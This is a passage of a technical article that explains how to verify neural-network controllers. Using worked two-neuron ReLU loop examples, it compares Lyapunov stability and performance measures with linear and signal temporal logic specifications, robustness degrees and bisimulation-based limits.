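# Stability and performance versus temporal logic in the verification of learning systems

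## Learned controllers and the two kinds of requirement

A controller is a device or program that measures the state of a physical system and sets the system's input accordingly, as a thermostat does for a room or an autopilot for an aircraft. A learned controller computes the input with a neural network, trained on data or by trial and error, instead of a formula that an engineer worked out by hand. Verification is the attempt to prove that the resulting system meets a written requirement.

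Such requirements come from two research traditions. Control engineers study stability and performance, which cover whether a system returns to its intended operating point after a push, how quickly it returns, and how strongly outside disturbances affect it. Computer scientists use a formal language called temporal logic to write rules about what must always, never or eventually happen while a system runs. A system can meet one kind of requirement and violate the other. A drone that returns to a height of two metres after every gust is stable, but it may break a rule against flying below one metre on the way. Conversely, a drone can obey a rule to stay inside its permitted airspace by circling there forever, without ever settling.

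### The closed loop

Engineers call the thing under control the plant. Its state x(t) is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, at time step t, and u(t) is the input from the controller. The plant's equations f give the next state, and the network π computes the input:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

Substituting one equation into the other gives x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). This equation describes the closed loop, in which the plant and controller act on each other. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form. A run is a sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2), ... that the loop passes through. If nothing random or external interferes, the starting state determines the whole run. Many plants follow differential equations instead, and the definitions below carry over with t as continuous time.

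A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through an activation function. In a ReLU network, short for rectified linear unit, that function is max(0, z), so a neuron outputs its sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. With one layer of such neurons the network computes

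π(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where training sets the weights W₁, W₂ and the biases b₁, b₂. Deeper networks repeat the pattern.

A neural network with only two neurons can be a usable controller. The network u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1) equals −x when x is between −1 and 1. It stays at −1 for larger x and at 1 for smaller x, like a motor that has reached its maximum force. In the plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), any nonzero state grows by 50% at each step without a controller. With this controller, the state halves at each step while it is between −1 and 1.

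For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. Tran and Xiang (2020) note in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that, in the worst case, the number of pieces an exact analysis must track grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Why good test averages leave the question open

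Developers usually judge a learned controller by its average score over many test runs. But a safety requirement applies to every run, and the average can be good even when some runs fail badly.

In the two-neuron loop, every run that starts strictly between −2 and 2 converges to zero. At exactly 2, the plant's drift and the controller's limited force cancel, and the state stays there. Beyond 2, the state grows without bound. If a tester draws 1,000 starting states at random between −2.001 and 2.001, there is about a 61% chance that all of them converge. Every test then passes, even though the loop diverges from some of its permitted starting states. More tests make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because finitely many tests cannot cover a continuum of starting states.

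Short tests also miss failures. A run from 2.0005 reaches about 2.03 after ten steps, so a ten-step test that checks only that the state stays below 3 will pass, even though the state crosses 3 at step 19.

A few lines of algebra show that the boundary for this loop is 2. Larger networks cannot be analyzed this simply, and Tran and Xiang note that slight changes to an input can make them produce wrong outputs. Feedback makes this problem worse, because a wrong output at one step changes the state at the next, and the network may soon receive inputs unlike its training data. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list poor performance on such unfamiliar inputs among the known weaknesses of learned robot controllers.

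### Stability and performance

The mathematics of stability is much older than learned controllers. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion* in 1892, according to a biography from the University of St Andrews. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lyapunov stability theory* credits him with both central concepts, stability and asymptotic stability. These concepts apply to any system whose state evolves by fixed equations, including a plant controlled by a trained network.

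Take the equilibrium, a state that the loop never leaves if it starts there undisturbed, to be x = 0, and write ‖x‖ for the distance from it. The equilibrium is stable if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.

However tight a tolerance ε one picks, all runs that start close enough stay within it forever. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and, in addition,

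there is an η > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < η implies ‖x(t)‖ → 0 as t → ∞.

So nearby runs stay close and also converge. The region of attraction collects all the starting states from which this convergence happens:

R = { x(0) : ‖x(t)‖ → 0 as t → ∞ }.

*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) gives these definitions for loops with neural controllers. The loop is globally asymptotically stable if the equilibrium is stable and R is the whole state space.

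In the two-neuron loop, zero is asymptotically stable and R is the open interval from −2 to 2. If the controller's slope near zero is −2.5 instead of −1, the loop there becomes x(t+1) = −x(t). The state then flips sign forever at constant size, so zero is stable but not asymptotically stable. Convergence without stability is also possible. In some systems that mathematicians have constructed, every run eventually reaches the equilibrium, but some runs that start arbitrarily near it first move far away. The definition of asymptotic stability therefore needs both clauses. *Stability, as told by its developers* describes a confusion over such basic concepts that has built up since Lyapunov's memoir, partly because authors cite theorems second-hand.

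Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every run.

Asymptotic stability puts no limit on how long convergence takes, so a loop that needs a million steps to halve its error can still be asymptotically stable. Exponential stability adds a rate by requiring that, near the equilibrium, ‖x(t)‖ ≤ cλᵗ‖x(0)‖ for some constant c and some λ below 1. Engineers usually want more specific numbers. Let y(t) be the measured output and r its target value.

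- Settling time, for a tolerance band β: Tₛ = min { T : |y(t) − r| ≤ β for all t ≥ T }. It is the time after which the output stays within the band for good.
- Overshoot: M = max over t of (y(t) − r) / (r − y(0)), or zero if that is negative. It measures how far the output shoots past the target, as a fraction of the distance it had to travel.
- Accumulated squared error: J = Σ |y(t) − r|², summed over all steps. It grows with the size of the errors and with how long they last.
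- Gain, for a disturbance w(t) that enters the plant while the loop starts at rest: γ = sup √(Σ‖y(t)‖²) / √(Σ‖w(t)‖²), taken over all nonzero disturbances considered. It is the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance.

Designers adapt these to the task. Li and colleagues, for example, sum a general cost c(x(t), u(t)) over a limited number of steps. This cost can also penalise heavy use of the motors.

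Starting from x(0) = 1 with target 0, the two-neuron loop produces 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. It settles to within 0.02 of the target at step 6, has no overshoot, and has an accumulated squared error of 4/3. A controller with twice the slope and twice the maximum force produces 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. Its settling time and accumulated error are the same, but it overshoots by 50%. A specification that covers only settling time and accumulated error therefore cannot distinguish the two controllers.

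With a disturbance w(t) added to the right-hand side of the plant equation, the gain of the two-neuron loop depends heavily on which disturbances are considered. For disturbances too weak to drive the state beyond 1, the gain is 2. Over all possible disturbances, the gain is infinite, because a single push of size 3 moves the state out of the region of attraction and it never returns.

### Rules in temporal logic

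Temporal logic came into computer science from a different problem, the correctness of programs. In the 1970s most work on this problem dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop, and a program was correct if it stopped with the right answer. That definition doesn't fit an operating system, which is not supposed to stop. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, argued that two notions cover most of what one wants from either kind of program: invariance, where something holds throughout execution, and eventuality, where one event guarantees that another will follow. To express them, Pnueli borrowed two operators from philosophers' logic of tense. The paper is about programs, but it models a system as a set of states with transitions between them, and Pnueli remarked that this model covers programs that drive robots and engineering systems in general.

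Linear temporal logic (LTL) grew out of this. Its smallest parts are atomic predicates, statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "the speed is at most 3". The usual connectives (not, and, or, implies) combine them, and temporal operators relate them across the states of a run. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) illustrates the language with a robot that patrols an office, and several examples in this table follow the ones given there.

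| Formula | Meaning for a run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| □p | p holds at every step | The robot always stays within wifi range |
| ◇p | p holds at some step | The robot eventually reaches the charger |
| p U q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | The robot stays in the lab until its battery is full |
| ◇□p | from some step onwards, p holds forever | The robot ends up at the charger for good |
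| □◇p | p holds again and again without end | The robot keeps returning to the kitchen |
| □(p → ◇q) | whenever p holds, q holds then or later | After every request the robot delivers a cup |

The order of the operators matters. If p means "at the charger", a robot that visits the charger every hour and leaves again satisfies □◇p but violates ◇□p. Tumova and colleagues connect the pattern ◇□p with convergence. In the two-neuron loop, the run that starts at 1 satisfies ◇□(|x| ≤ 0.1), because the state reaches 0.0625 at step 4 and only shrinks afterwards.

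LTL has no measure of elapsed time, so the formula ◇p is true whether p happens in the next second or in a thousand years. Pnueli mentioned the question of whether a system responds within milliseconds or seconds, but set it aside. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds time limits to the operators and uses atomic predicates that compare a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, written μ(x) ≥ 0. The formula □_[a,b] p means that p holds at all times between a and b from now, ◇_[a,b] p means that p holds at some time in that window, and p U_[a,b] q means that q holds at some time in the window and p holds until then.

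Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, use a rule of this kind for a signal s: if it drops to −10 or below, it must rise to 10 or above within 2 time units. In STL notation this is

□( s ≤ −10 → ◇_[0,2] s ≥ 10 ).

One paper, which uses a closely related logic with time limits called metric temporal logic, plots two signals that both satisfy the same rule, one comfortably and the other only just. A little noise can make the second signal fail, yet a true-or-false check rates the two original signals the same.

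### The robustness degree

For this reason, STL has a second way to evaluate a formula, which returns a number, the robustness degree ρ, instead of true or false. The usual reference is *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010). A predicate μ(x) ≥ 0 at time t has the value μ(x(t)). "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over its time window, and "eventually" takes the maximum. For p U q, each moment in the window gets the smaller of q's value at that moment and p's lowest value up to it, and ρ is the largest of these results.

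As an example, take the rule that x stays at or below 1.2 during the first four steps and drops to 0.1 or below at some point in that time:

□_[0,4](x ≤ 1.2) ∧ ◇_[0,4](x ≤ 0.1).

The two-neuron loop, started at 1, gives the run 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625. The margin 1.2 − x is smallest at the start, where it is 0.2. The margin 0.1 − x is largest at the end, where it is 0.0375. The robustness degree of the whole rule is the smaller of these, 0.0375. Any run that differs from this one by less than 0.0375 at every step also satisfies the rule. With a deadline of three steps instead of four, the robustness degree would be −0.025, and the run would violate the rule.

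A positive robustness value means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that the run violates it. A value of zero doesn't determine which, as *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) points out. For example, a state of exactly 1.2 satisfies "x ≤ 1.2" and violates its negation, but both formulas have robustness zero there.

The robustness value can be read as a distance, under some conditions. Fainekos and Pappas originally defined the robustness degree of a satisfying run as its distance from the set of all violating runs. They then proved that the value from the minimum-and-maximum rules never exceeds that distance, so it is a safe estimate, though sometimes a very cautious one. For example, the formula "x ≥ 0 or not x ≥ 0" is true of every run, so no disturbance could make it false, yet at x = 0.2 the rules give only 0.2. Recent STL papers such as *Unfolding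 Continuous Time* (2026) call the computed value itself the robustness degree, which is now the common usage. The distance reading also requires that the predicate functions measure distance. Writing 10(1.2 − x) ≥ 0 in place of 1.2 − x ≥ 0 leaves the requirement unchanged but makes its robustness ten times larger. A requirement that combines a speed limit with a minimum clearance compares metres per second with metres, so someone has to decide how to scale them.

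### Safety and liveness

Some temporal rules can be broken at an identifiable moment in a run, while others cannot. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction exact. It treats a property as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. In a safety property, every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a satisfying run. In a liveness property, every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

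The rule □p is a safety property, since one step without p breaks it permanently. The rules ◇p, □◇p and ◇□p are liveness properties if p can occur, because p could still occur however long it has been absent. Convergence to an equilibrium is also a liveness property. The rule p U q combines both kinds, since q must eventually happen (liveness) and p must hold until it does (safety). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

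Adding a deadline turns an "eventually" requirement from a liveness property into a safety property. The rule ◇_[0,10] p is violated once step 10 has passed without p, and nothing later can change that. Many requirements that engineers informally describe with "eventually" have an implied deadline, so they are safety properties too.

Their definition of liveness allows any continuation, including ones the plant could never produce. If the two-neuron loop starts at 3, its state will never come near zero, but ◇(|x| ≤ 0.1) is still a liveness property. The classification depends only on the rule, not on whether a particular loop satisfies it.

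In testing, a finite recording can refute □p but can never confirm it over unlimited time. It can confirm ◇p but never refute it, and it can do neither for ◇□p. Alpern and Schneider note that safety proofs rest on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every step. For plants with continuous states, a barrier function serves this purpose. Liveness proofs instead need a measure of remaining progress that cannot decrease forever.

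### What "verified" means

When researchers report that they have verified a learned controller, the claim has this form:

for every starting state x(0) in a stated set X₀, the run of x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) satisfies the requirement φ.

Manganaris and colleagues use this form to compare the literature on learned robot controllers. The requirement φ may be a temporal-logic formula or convergence to an equilibrium. If disturbances act on the plant, the claim must also specify the set of possible disturbances and hold for every disturbance in that set.

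A small change to X₀ can decide whether the claim is true. In the two-neuron loop, every run from [−1.9, 1.9] converges to zero, but the claim is false for [−2, 2] because runs that start at −2 or 2 stay there. The claim also depends on the equations f. If the real plant multiplies its state by 1.6 at each step instead of 1.5, the region of attraction shrinks to about ±1.67 and the claim for [−1.9, 1.9] fails, even though the proof about the model is correct.

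The claim also concerns the closed loop, not the network by itself. According to Tran and Xiang, requirements in work on networks alone usually restrict the network's outputs, whereas requirements for a closed loop restrict the plant's states. A proof that small changes in a network's input cause only small changes in its output is useful, but it does not establish where the plant will be after a thousand steps.

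Finally, the method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. A sound method may still fail to reach a verdict. The verification program that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" often comes from bounds that are correct but loose. For example, when x is between −1 and 1 in the two-neuron loop, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that bounds the plant's term 1.5x and the controller's term u separately gets ±1.5 and ±1, adds them, and concludes only that the next state lies between −2.5 and 2.5. These bounds are too loose to prove that the state stays between −1 and 1.

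Better methods give tighter bounds, but no method can be expected to settle every case quickly. Detailleur and colleagues cite a result that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general even for a loop whose network has a single neuron, so an algorithm that always answers exactly probably needs exponential time on some instances. STL verification is harder still. Tumova and colleagues describe it as generally undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

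Much published evidence about learned controllers falls short of proof but can still be valuable. A proof establishes that every run of the model from the stated starting set satisfies the requirement. A search for counterexamples, or falsification, can show that the requirement fails by finding a violating run, but finding none guarantees nothing. A statistical estimate bounds the probability of failure when starting states are drawn from a specified distribution. For example, 1,000 independent random runs without a failure put that probability below 0.3% at 95% confidence.

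## One small controller checked both ways

A loop small enough to work out by hand shows that neither kind of property implies the other. Its plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), so without a controller the state grows by 20% at each step. The controller is the two-neuron network from the earlier loop, now with an adjustable slope k:

u = −sat(kx), where sat(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1.

As before, the input is proportional to the state, with gain k, until it saturates at −1 or 1. A larger k makes the controller react more strongly to small errors. With k = 0.7, the loop is asymptotically stable but violates two simple temporal rules. With k = 2.3, it satisfies a temporal rule forever, although its equilibrium is unstable.

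### k = 0.7: stable, but late and through a forbidden band

While |x| is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, the controller does not saturate, and x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) = 0.5x(t), so the state halves at each step. Above 1.43 the controller pushes at full force, and x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1. The state then moves closer to zero only if 1.2x − 1 < x, which means x < 5. At exactly 5 the state stays where it is.

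While x is above 1.43, its distance from this edge grows by 20% at each step, because 5 − (1.2x − 1) = 1.2(5 − x). A state that starts between 1.43 and 5 therefore falls until it drops below 1.43, and then it halves at each step. Negative states behave symmetrically. So every run that starts strictly between −5 and 5 converges to zero, and runs that start further out diverge. Inside this interval |x| also shrinks at every step, so runs that start close to zero stay close. Zero is therefore asymptotically stable, and its region of attraction is exactly the open interval from −5 to 5.

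A better-trained network could not widen this interval, because no input between −1 and 1 lowers a state of 5 or more. *Ball on a beam* (2010) gives the general fact for unstable plants with limited input. Under any feedback, the region of attraction lies inside the set of states from which some permitted input can bring the plant to the equilibrium.

The run from x(0) = 4 looks like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
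|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 4 | 3.80 | 3.56 | 3.27 | 2.93 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Suppose the specification requires the state to come within 0.1 of zero in ten steps, ◇_[0,10](|x| ≤ 0.1). The run takes 11 steps, so it violates the specification, with a robustness degree of about −0.08. Suppose also that states from 2 to 3 are forbidden, □¬(2 ≤ x ≤ 3). The run enters this band at step 4 and leaves it at step 7.

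A designer could repair the first failure by allowing 11 steps, which is enough for every start from −4 to 4. But no single deadline works for the whole region of attraction. A run from 4.999, which is 0.001 from the edge, takes 45 steps to drop below 1.43 and another four to come within 0.1, for a total of 49. Each time the starting distance from the edge shrinks tenfold, the run takes about 13 more steps, so the number of steps has no upper limit.

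Even exponential stability doesn't guarantee that the loop meets the deadline. This loop is exponentially stable, with the error halving at each step near zero, but the delay arises further out, where the controller has reached its limit. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (Bingöl, 2026) lists saturation among the effects that can delay a deadline or remove it. The loop lacks the stronger property of fixed-time stability, in which every run reaches the equilibrium within one time bound that does not depend on the starting state.

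The forbidden band is a harder problem, because no controller with the same force limit can converge from 4 without entering it. From any state above 3, the next state is above 1.2 × 3 − 1 = 2.6, so a run coming down from 4 must enter the band. A controller that applies u = −0.8 would hold the state at 4, which satisfies the rule but never converges. More training can't resolve this conflict. Resolving it requires giving up the starting state, the band or the convergence requirement, or installing a stronger motor.

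This qualifies a common ranking of the two requirements. In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) write that a safe controller need not be stable, train a separate certificate for each property, and describe stability as a more restrictive form of safety. That description is reasonable when the forbidden states lie outside the region to which stability confines the runs. Here they lie between the starting state and the equilibrium, so convergence makes the violation certain.

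### k = 2.3: inside the bounds for ever, but unstable

With k = 2.3 the controller saturates once |x| exceeds 1/2.3, or about 0.435. Below that, the loop is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 2.3x(t) = −1.1x(t).

The rule □(|x| ≤ 0.5) holds for all time from any start with |x| ≤ 0.5. If |x| is at most 0.435, the next state has a size of at most 1.1 × 0.435, about 0.478. If x is between 0.435 and 0.5, the next state is 1.2x − 1, which lies between −0.478 and −0.4, and negative states again mirror this. In both cases the next state also satisfies |x| ≤ 0.5, so the same argument applies to every later step.

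Yet zero is unstable, because the factor −1.1 flips the sign of a small error and makes it 10% larger at each step. A run from 0.001 exceeds 0.1 at step 49, and starting closer to zero only delays this. The growth stops where the controller saturates. From every nonzero start with |x| ≤ 0.5, the state eventually switches between positive and negative values with magnitudes between about 0.426 and 0.478.

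These two numbers come from tracking y = |x| from one step to the next. The next y is 1.1y if y is at most 0.435, and 1 − 1.2y if y is larger. The largest value this can produce is 0.478, at the switch between the two formulas, and the step after that gives 1 − 1.2 × 0.478 = 0.426. Once y is between these two values, it stays between them.

The graph of this rule is a tent with slopes 1.1 and −1.2. Ghosh and Simpson (2024) state in *Robust chaos in $\mathbb{R}^n$* that a tent-shaped map with slopes α and −β has a chaotic attractor if α, β and 1/α + 1/β are all above 1. Here the sum is about 1.74. The swing therefore does not normally settle into a repeating cycle, and runs that start almost together drift apart. One exception is a run that starts at 5/11, which alternates between 5/11 and −5/11, but even the smallest deviation grows.

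Some runs do converge. A run that starts at exactly 5/6 reaches zero in one step, because 1.2 × 5/6 − 1 = 0, and other starting states further out also converge. These states are isolated points, so a randomly drawn starting state would practically never be one of them.

Control engineers call a set forward-invariant if no run leaves it, and the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is forward-invariant for this loop. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) infer in a footnote to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* that a controller with a forward-invariant set is stable. The loop with k = 2.3 is a counterexample in the sense of stability used here.

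The two properties also hold for different ranges of k. Near zero, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − k, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable when k is between 0.2 and 2.2. For starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, the rule □(|x| ≤ 0.5) holds up to k = 2.4. If k rises from 2.1 to 2.3, the equilibrium is no longer stable, but the rule still holds. At k = 3 the rule fails too, because a start at x = 1/3 moves to −0.6 in one step.

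| Property | k = 0.7 | k = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero is asymptotically stable | Yes, with region −5 < x < 5 | No |
| Always −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, from every start in that range | Yes | Yes |
| Eventually within 0.1 of zero for good, from every start in that range | Yes | No, only from zero itself |
| Within 0.1 of zero in 10 steps, from 4 | No, at step 11 | No, at no step |
| Never between 2 and 3, from 4 | No | No |

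This independence does not come from neural networks. Bingöl traces a related property to work by Kamenkov in 1953 and Dorato in 1961. It requires runs that start within one bound to stay within a second, larger bound during a fixed time window. In temporal logic, this is an "always" rule with a time limit. The property requires neither an equilibrium nor convergence, and Bingöl notes that it is independent of asymptotic stability.

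### The same split in trained controllers

The closest published match is a car that drives at constant speed and should follow a straight path. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a steering network with five hidden ReLU neurons and a second network to serve as a barrier function. A solver then proved that if the car starts within distance 1 of the path and roughly aligned with it, it never strays more than 5 from the path or turns more than 90 degrees away from it, however long it drives. In their simulation from one of these starts, the verified controller kept the car within the safety bounds but far from the path.

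Retraining with a wider safety margin reduced the error, but it still settled above 0.5. The simulated car converged to the path only after training included terms that reward stopping at the target and penalise stopping elsewhere. Versions that settled faster tended to overshoot more, so a deadline and a limit on overshoot could favour different versions. The safety property was proved, but convergence was judged from simulated runs.

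A controller can also stay safe by achieving very little. In *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (2022), one of the learned controllers for a four-legged robot had safety violations in only 4% of episodes but did not reach the goal in any of 100 episodes. It would still have ranked highly under a safety rule alone.

Trained controllers also show behaviour like the endless swing at k = 2.3. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained controllers by trial and error on simulated tasks and measured how fast two nearly identical runs separate. On one task, balancing a pole on a cart, controllers trained with the Dreamer V3 method scored well, but their runs kept circling within a high-scoring region instead of converging, and small differences between runs grew. Two other methods produced converging runs on the same task,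 so the task did not force the circling. Young and Pugeault measured scores rather than checking temporal rules, and their growth rates are estimates from 20 starting states per trained controller. But a rule that only required the state to stay in the high-scoring region would not have distinguished the circling runs from the converging ones.

A requirement that covers only a short time window can miss a later failure. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) reports that a surprisingly large fraction of networks trained to imitate an optimal controller failed to stabilise the plant, despite good accuracy on test data. One network closely tracked the optimal run until about time 15 and then became unstable. It would have met a requirement to stay near the optimal run for the first ten time units.

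Trained networks also tend to miss the equilibrium slightly. If training leaves the k = 0.7 controller with a constant error of 0.02 in its output, the loop near zero becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.02 and settles at 0.04. The rule ◇□(|x| ≤ 0.1) still holds for runs that start near zero, but zero is no longer an equilibrium, so a stability proof for zero must fail. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) describes such lasting errors as a known weakness of controllers trained by trial and error. Its remedy mimics a controller that adds up past errors and corrects for them, and it cut the remaining error by up to 52%.

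Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues instead build the equilibrium into the network by subtracting its output at the target state from its output at every state. Whether 0.04 counts as a failure depends on the job, and for a room heater it hardly matters.

### What the example leaves out

Both verdicts above assume that there is no disturbance and that the plant's equations are known exactly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) calls stability under these conditions nominal. A disturbance can push even the k = 0.7 loop out of its region of attraction.

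A model error can shrink the region of attraction, as it did for the earlier loop, but it can also make an unstable equilibrium stable. If the real plant multiplies its state by 1.35 at each step instead of 1.2, the edge of the region for k = 0.7 moves to about 2.86 and the run from 4 diverges. But with k = 2.3, the factor near zero becomes 1.35 − 2.3 = −0.95, so the equilibrium is now asymptotically stable.

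One dimension also makes obstacles look harder to avoid, and invariance easier to prove, than they are in higher dimensions. A run from 4 to zero on a line cannot get round a band, whereas a robot on a floor can drive round an obstacle. Two lines of algebra showed that the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 maps into itself, but in several dimensions the natural invariant set is rarely a box, and the verification program α,β-CROWN takes boxes as input. Song and colleagues therefore train an additional, invertible network that distorts the state space until a box fits, and then use α,β-CROWN to check that the loop maps this box into itself. Their method found a proven forward-invariant set for each of 45 test systems with fixed controllers, while an adapted version of an earlier method found none.

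## What temporal logic can and cannot say about stability and performance

The loop with k = 2.3 satisfied a temporal rule forever even though its equilibrium was unstable. A different formula might have detected that loop's instability. But no single LTL or STL formula is true of all stable loops and no unstable ones, provided its atomic predicates keep the same truth value near the equilibrium. Engineers can approximate stability by fixing the tolerances in advance, and a richer logic can state it exactly.

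### Every formula has a smallest threshold

A formula is a finite piece of text, so it contains finitely many thresholds. Convergence concerns every tolerance ε, including those smaller than any number in the formula. Consider two loops in the plane, with the equilibrium at the origin and r as the distance from it. Both turn the state a quarter-circle around the origin at each step. They differ in how they change the distance:

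Loop A: r(t+1) = 0.5 r(t)

Loop B: r(t+1) = max( 0.5 r(t), min(2 r(t), 0.05) )

The two loops behave identically at distances of 0.1 or more from the origin. Closer in, loop A keeps halving the distance, so its runs converge to the origin. Loop B pushes the state outwards if it is nearer than 0.05 and pulls it inwards if it is further away, so every run that starts away from the origin ends up circling it at radius 0.05. The origin is therefore asymptotically stable in loop A but unstable in loop B, where even a run that starts 0.000001 away ends up 0.05 away.

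Any formula whose predicates change truth value only at distances of 0.1 or more, such as ◇□(r ≤ 0.1), has the same truth value for both loops when they start from the same state. The loops pass through the same states until r drops below 0.1, and then both stay below 0.1, where no predicate changes. The two runs therefore produce the same sequence of true and false values. This also holds for formulas with time limits, because both runs enter each region at the same step.

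The formula ◇□(r ≤ 0.01) distinguishes these two loops, but a version of loop B that circles at radius 0.005 also satisfies it. A run converges exactly when it satisfies every formula in the infinite list ◇□(r ≤ 0.1), ◇□(r ≤ 0.01), ◇□(r ≤ 0.001) and so on, but no finite formula is equivalent to the whole list.

The condition on the predicates matters because a predicate can be any true-or-false function of the state. Suppose V is a Lyapunov function for the loop and f(x) is the next state. Then "V(f(x)) < V(x) or x = 0" is a predicate, and proving that it always holds helps to establish stability. That proof depends mainly on V, which someone had to find for this particular loop, and the temporal operator adds little.

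The robustness degree is another way to avoid the thresholds. The formula ◇□(−r ≥ 0) requires the run to reach the origin and stay there. It is false for both loops from any nonzero start, since neither ever reaches the origin exactly. Its robustness degree over unlimited time is −limsup r(t), the negative of the largest distance that the run keeps returning to, or arbitrarily close to. This is 0 for loop A and −0.05 for loop B, so the robustness degree distinguishes convergence from circling, which the truth value cannot do. It still describes only one run, and stability involves more than the convergence of single runs.

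### Systems that match step for step

The argument about loops A and B is an instance of a general argument based on bisimulation, a matching between the states of two systems. Matched states satisfy the same atomic predicates, and whenever one system takes a step, the other can take a step that leads to matched states again. Matched states therefore satisfy the same formulas of LTL and of several stronger logics. For loops A and B, one can match each state at distance 0.1 or more with itself, and all states closer than 0.1 with one another.

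Cuijpers showed in 2007 that bisimulation does not preserve the stability of an equilibrium. *Reasoning about Stability* (Viswanathan, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example. The state is a number from 0 to 1, and over each unit of time the system replaces it with its square root. Both 0 and 1 are equilibria. Every run that starts above 0 moves towards 1 (from 0.0001 it goes to 0.01, 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and so on), so 1 is asymptotically stable and 0 is unstable. If no predicates tell states apart, matching every state with every other is a bisimulation, and it matches the unstable equilibrium 0 with the stable equilibrium 1.

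Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that stability cannot be expressed in LTL, in CTL, which also describes branching futures, or in the even more expressive µ-calculus. Their example alone doesn't settle the matter, because the predicate "x ≤ 0.5" distinguishes 0 from 1. Loops A and B remove this objection for any finite set of thresholds away from the equilibrium. Adding operators for the interior and closure of a set doesn't help either, according to the same slides, which leave open what the right logic would be.

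A continuity condition adds the missing information about distance. For every ε there must be a δ such that all states within δ of a state x have their partners within ε of x's partners. Suppose this holds in both directions and the two equilibria are each other's only partners. A run that starts close enough to the first equilibrium then has a partner run that starts close to the second. If the second equilibrium is stable, the partner run stays close to it, and continuity in the other direction keeps the first run close to the first equilibrium. The slides require only that the equilibria be partners, which is too weak, because pairing every state with every state meets that requirement and also passes the slides' continuity test.

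Prabhakar, Dullerud and Viswanathan studied a stronger kind of stability, that of a whole reference run, in which a system that starts near the ideal starting state must stay near the ideal behaviour. In *Pre-orders for Reasoning about Stability* (2012) they showed that the earlier continuity conditions do not preserve this property, but that uniform continuity, where one δ works for all states, does. *Pre-orders for reasoning about stability properties with respect to input* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for systems that receive inputs and gives counterexamples showing that plain continuity is not enough. *Stability Preserving Simulations and Bisimulations for Hybrid Systems* (2015) recasts many classical stability proofs as matchings with a simpler system that is obviously stable. A Lyapunov function is one such matching, since it maps each state to a single number that never increases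 as the system runs.

Many verification tools divide the state space into finitely many regions and analyse a graph that records which region can follow which. This can be enough to check a safety rule. But Prabhakar and García Soto, in *Foundations of Quantitative Predicate Abstraction for Stability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, point out that the graph gives no useful information about stability, because it does not record whether the state gets closer to the equilibrium. They weight each edge by the largest possible ratio of the state's distance from the equilibrium after the move to its distance before. The system is stable if all weights are finite and no cycle has a product of weights above 1, and asymptotically stable if every cycle's product is also below 1.

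In the two-gain example, the loop with k = 2.3 alternates between positive and negative states near zero, and each move multiplies the distance from zero by 1.1. The cycle therefore has weight 1.21 and fails the test. With k = 0.7, the state keeps its sign and the weight is 0.5, so the loop passes.

### Stability belongs to the set of runs

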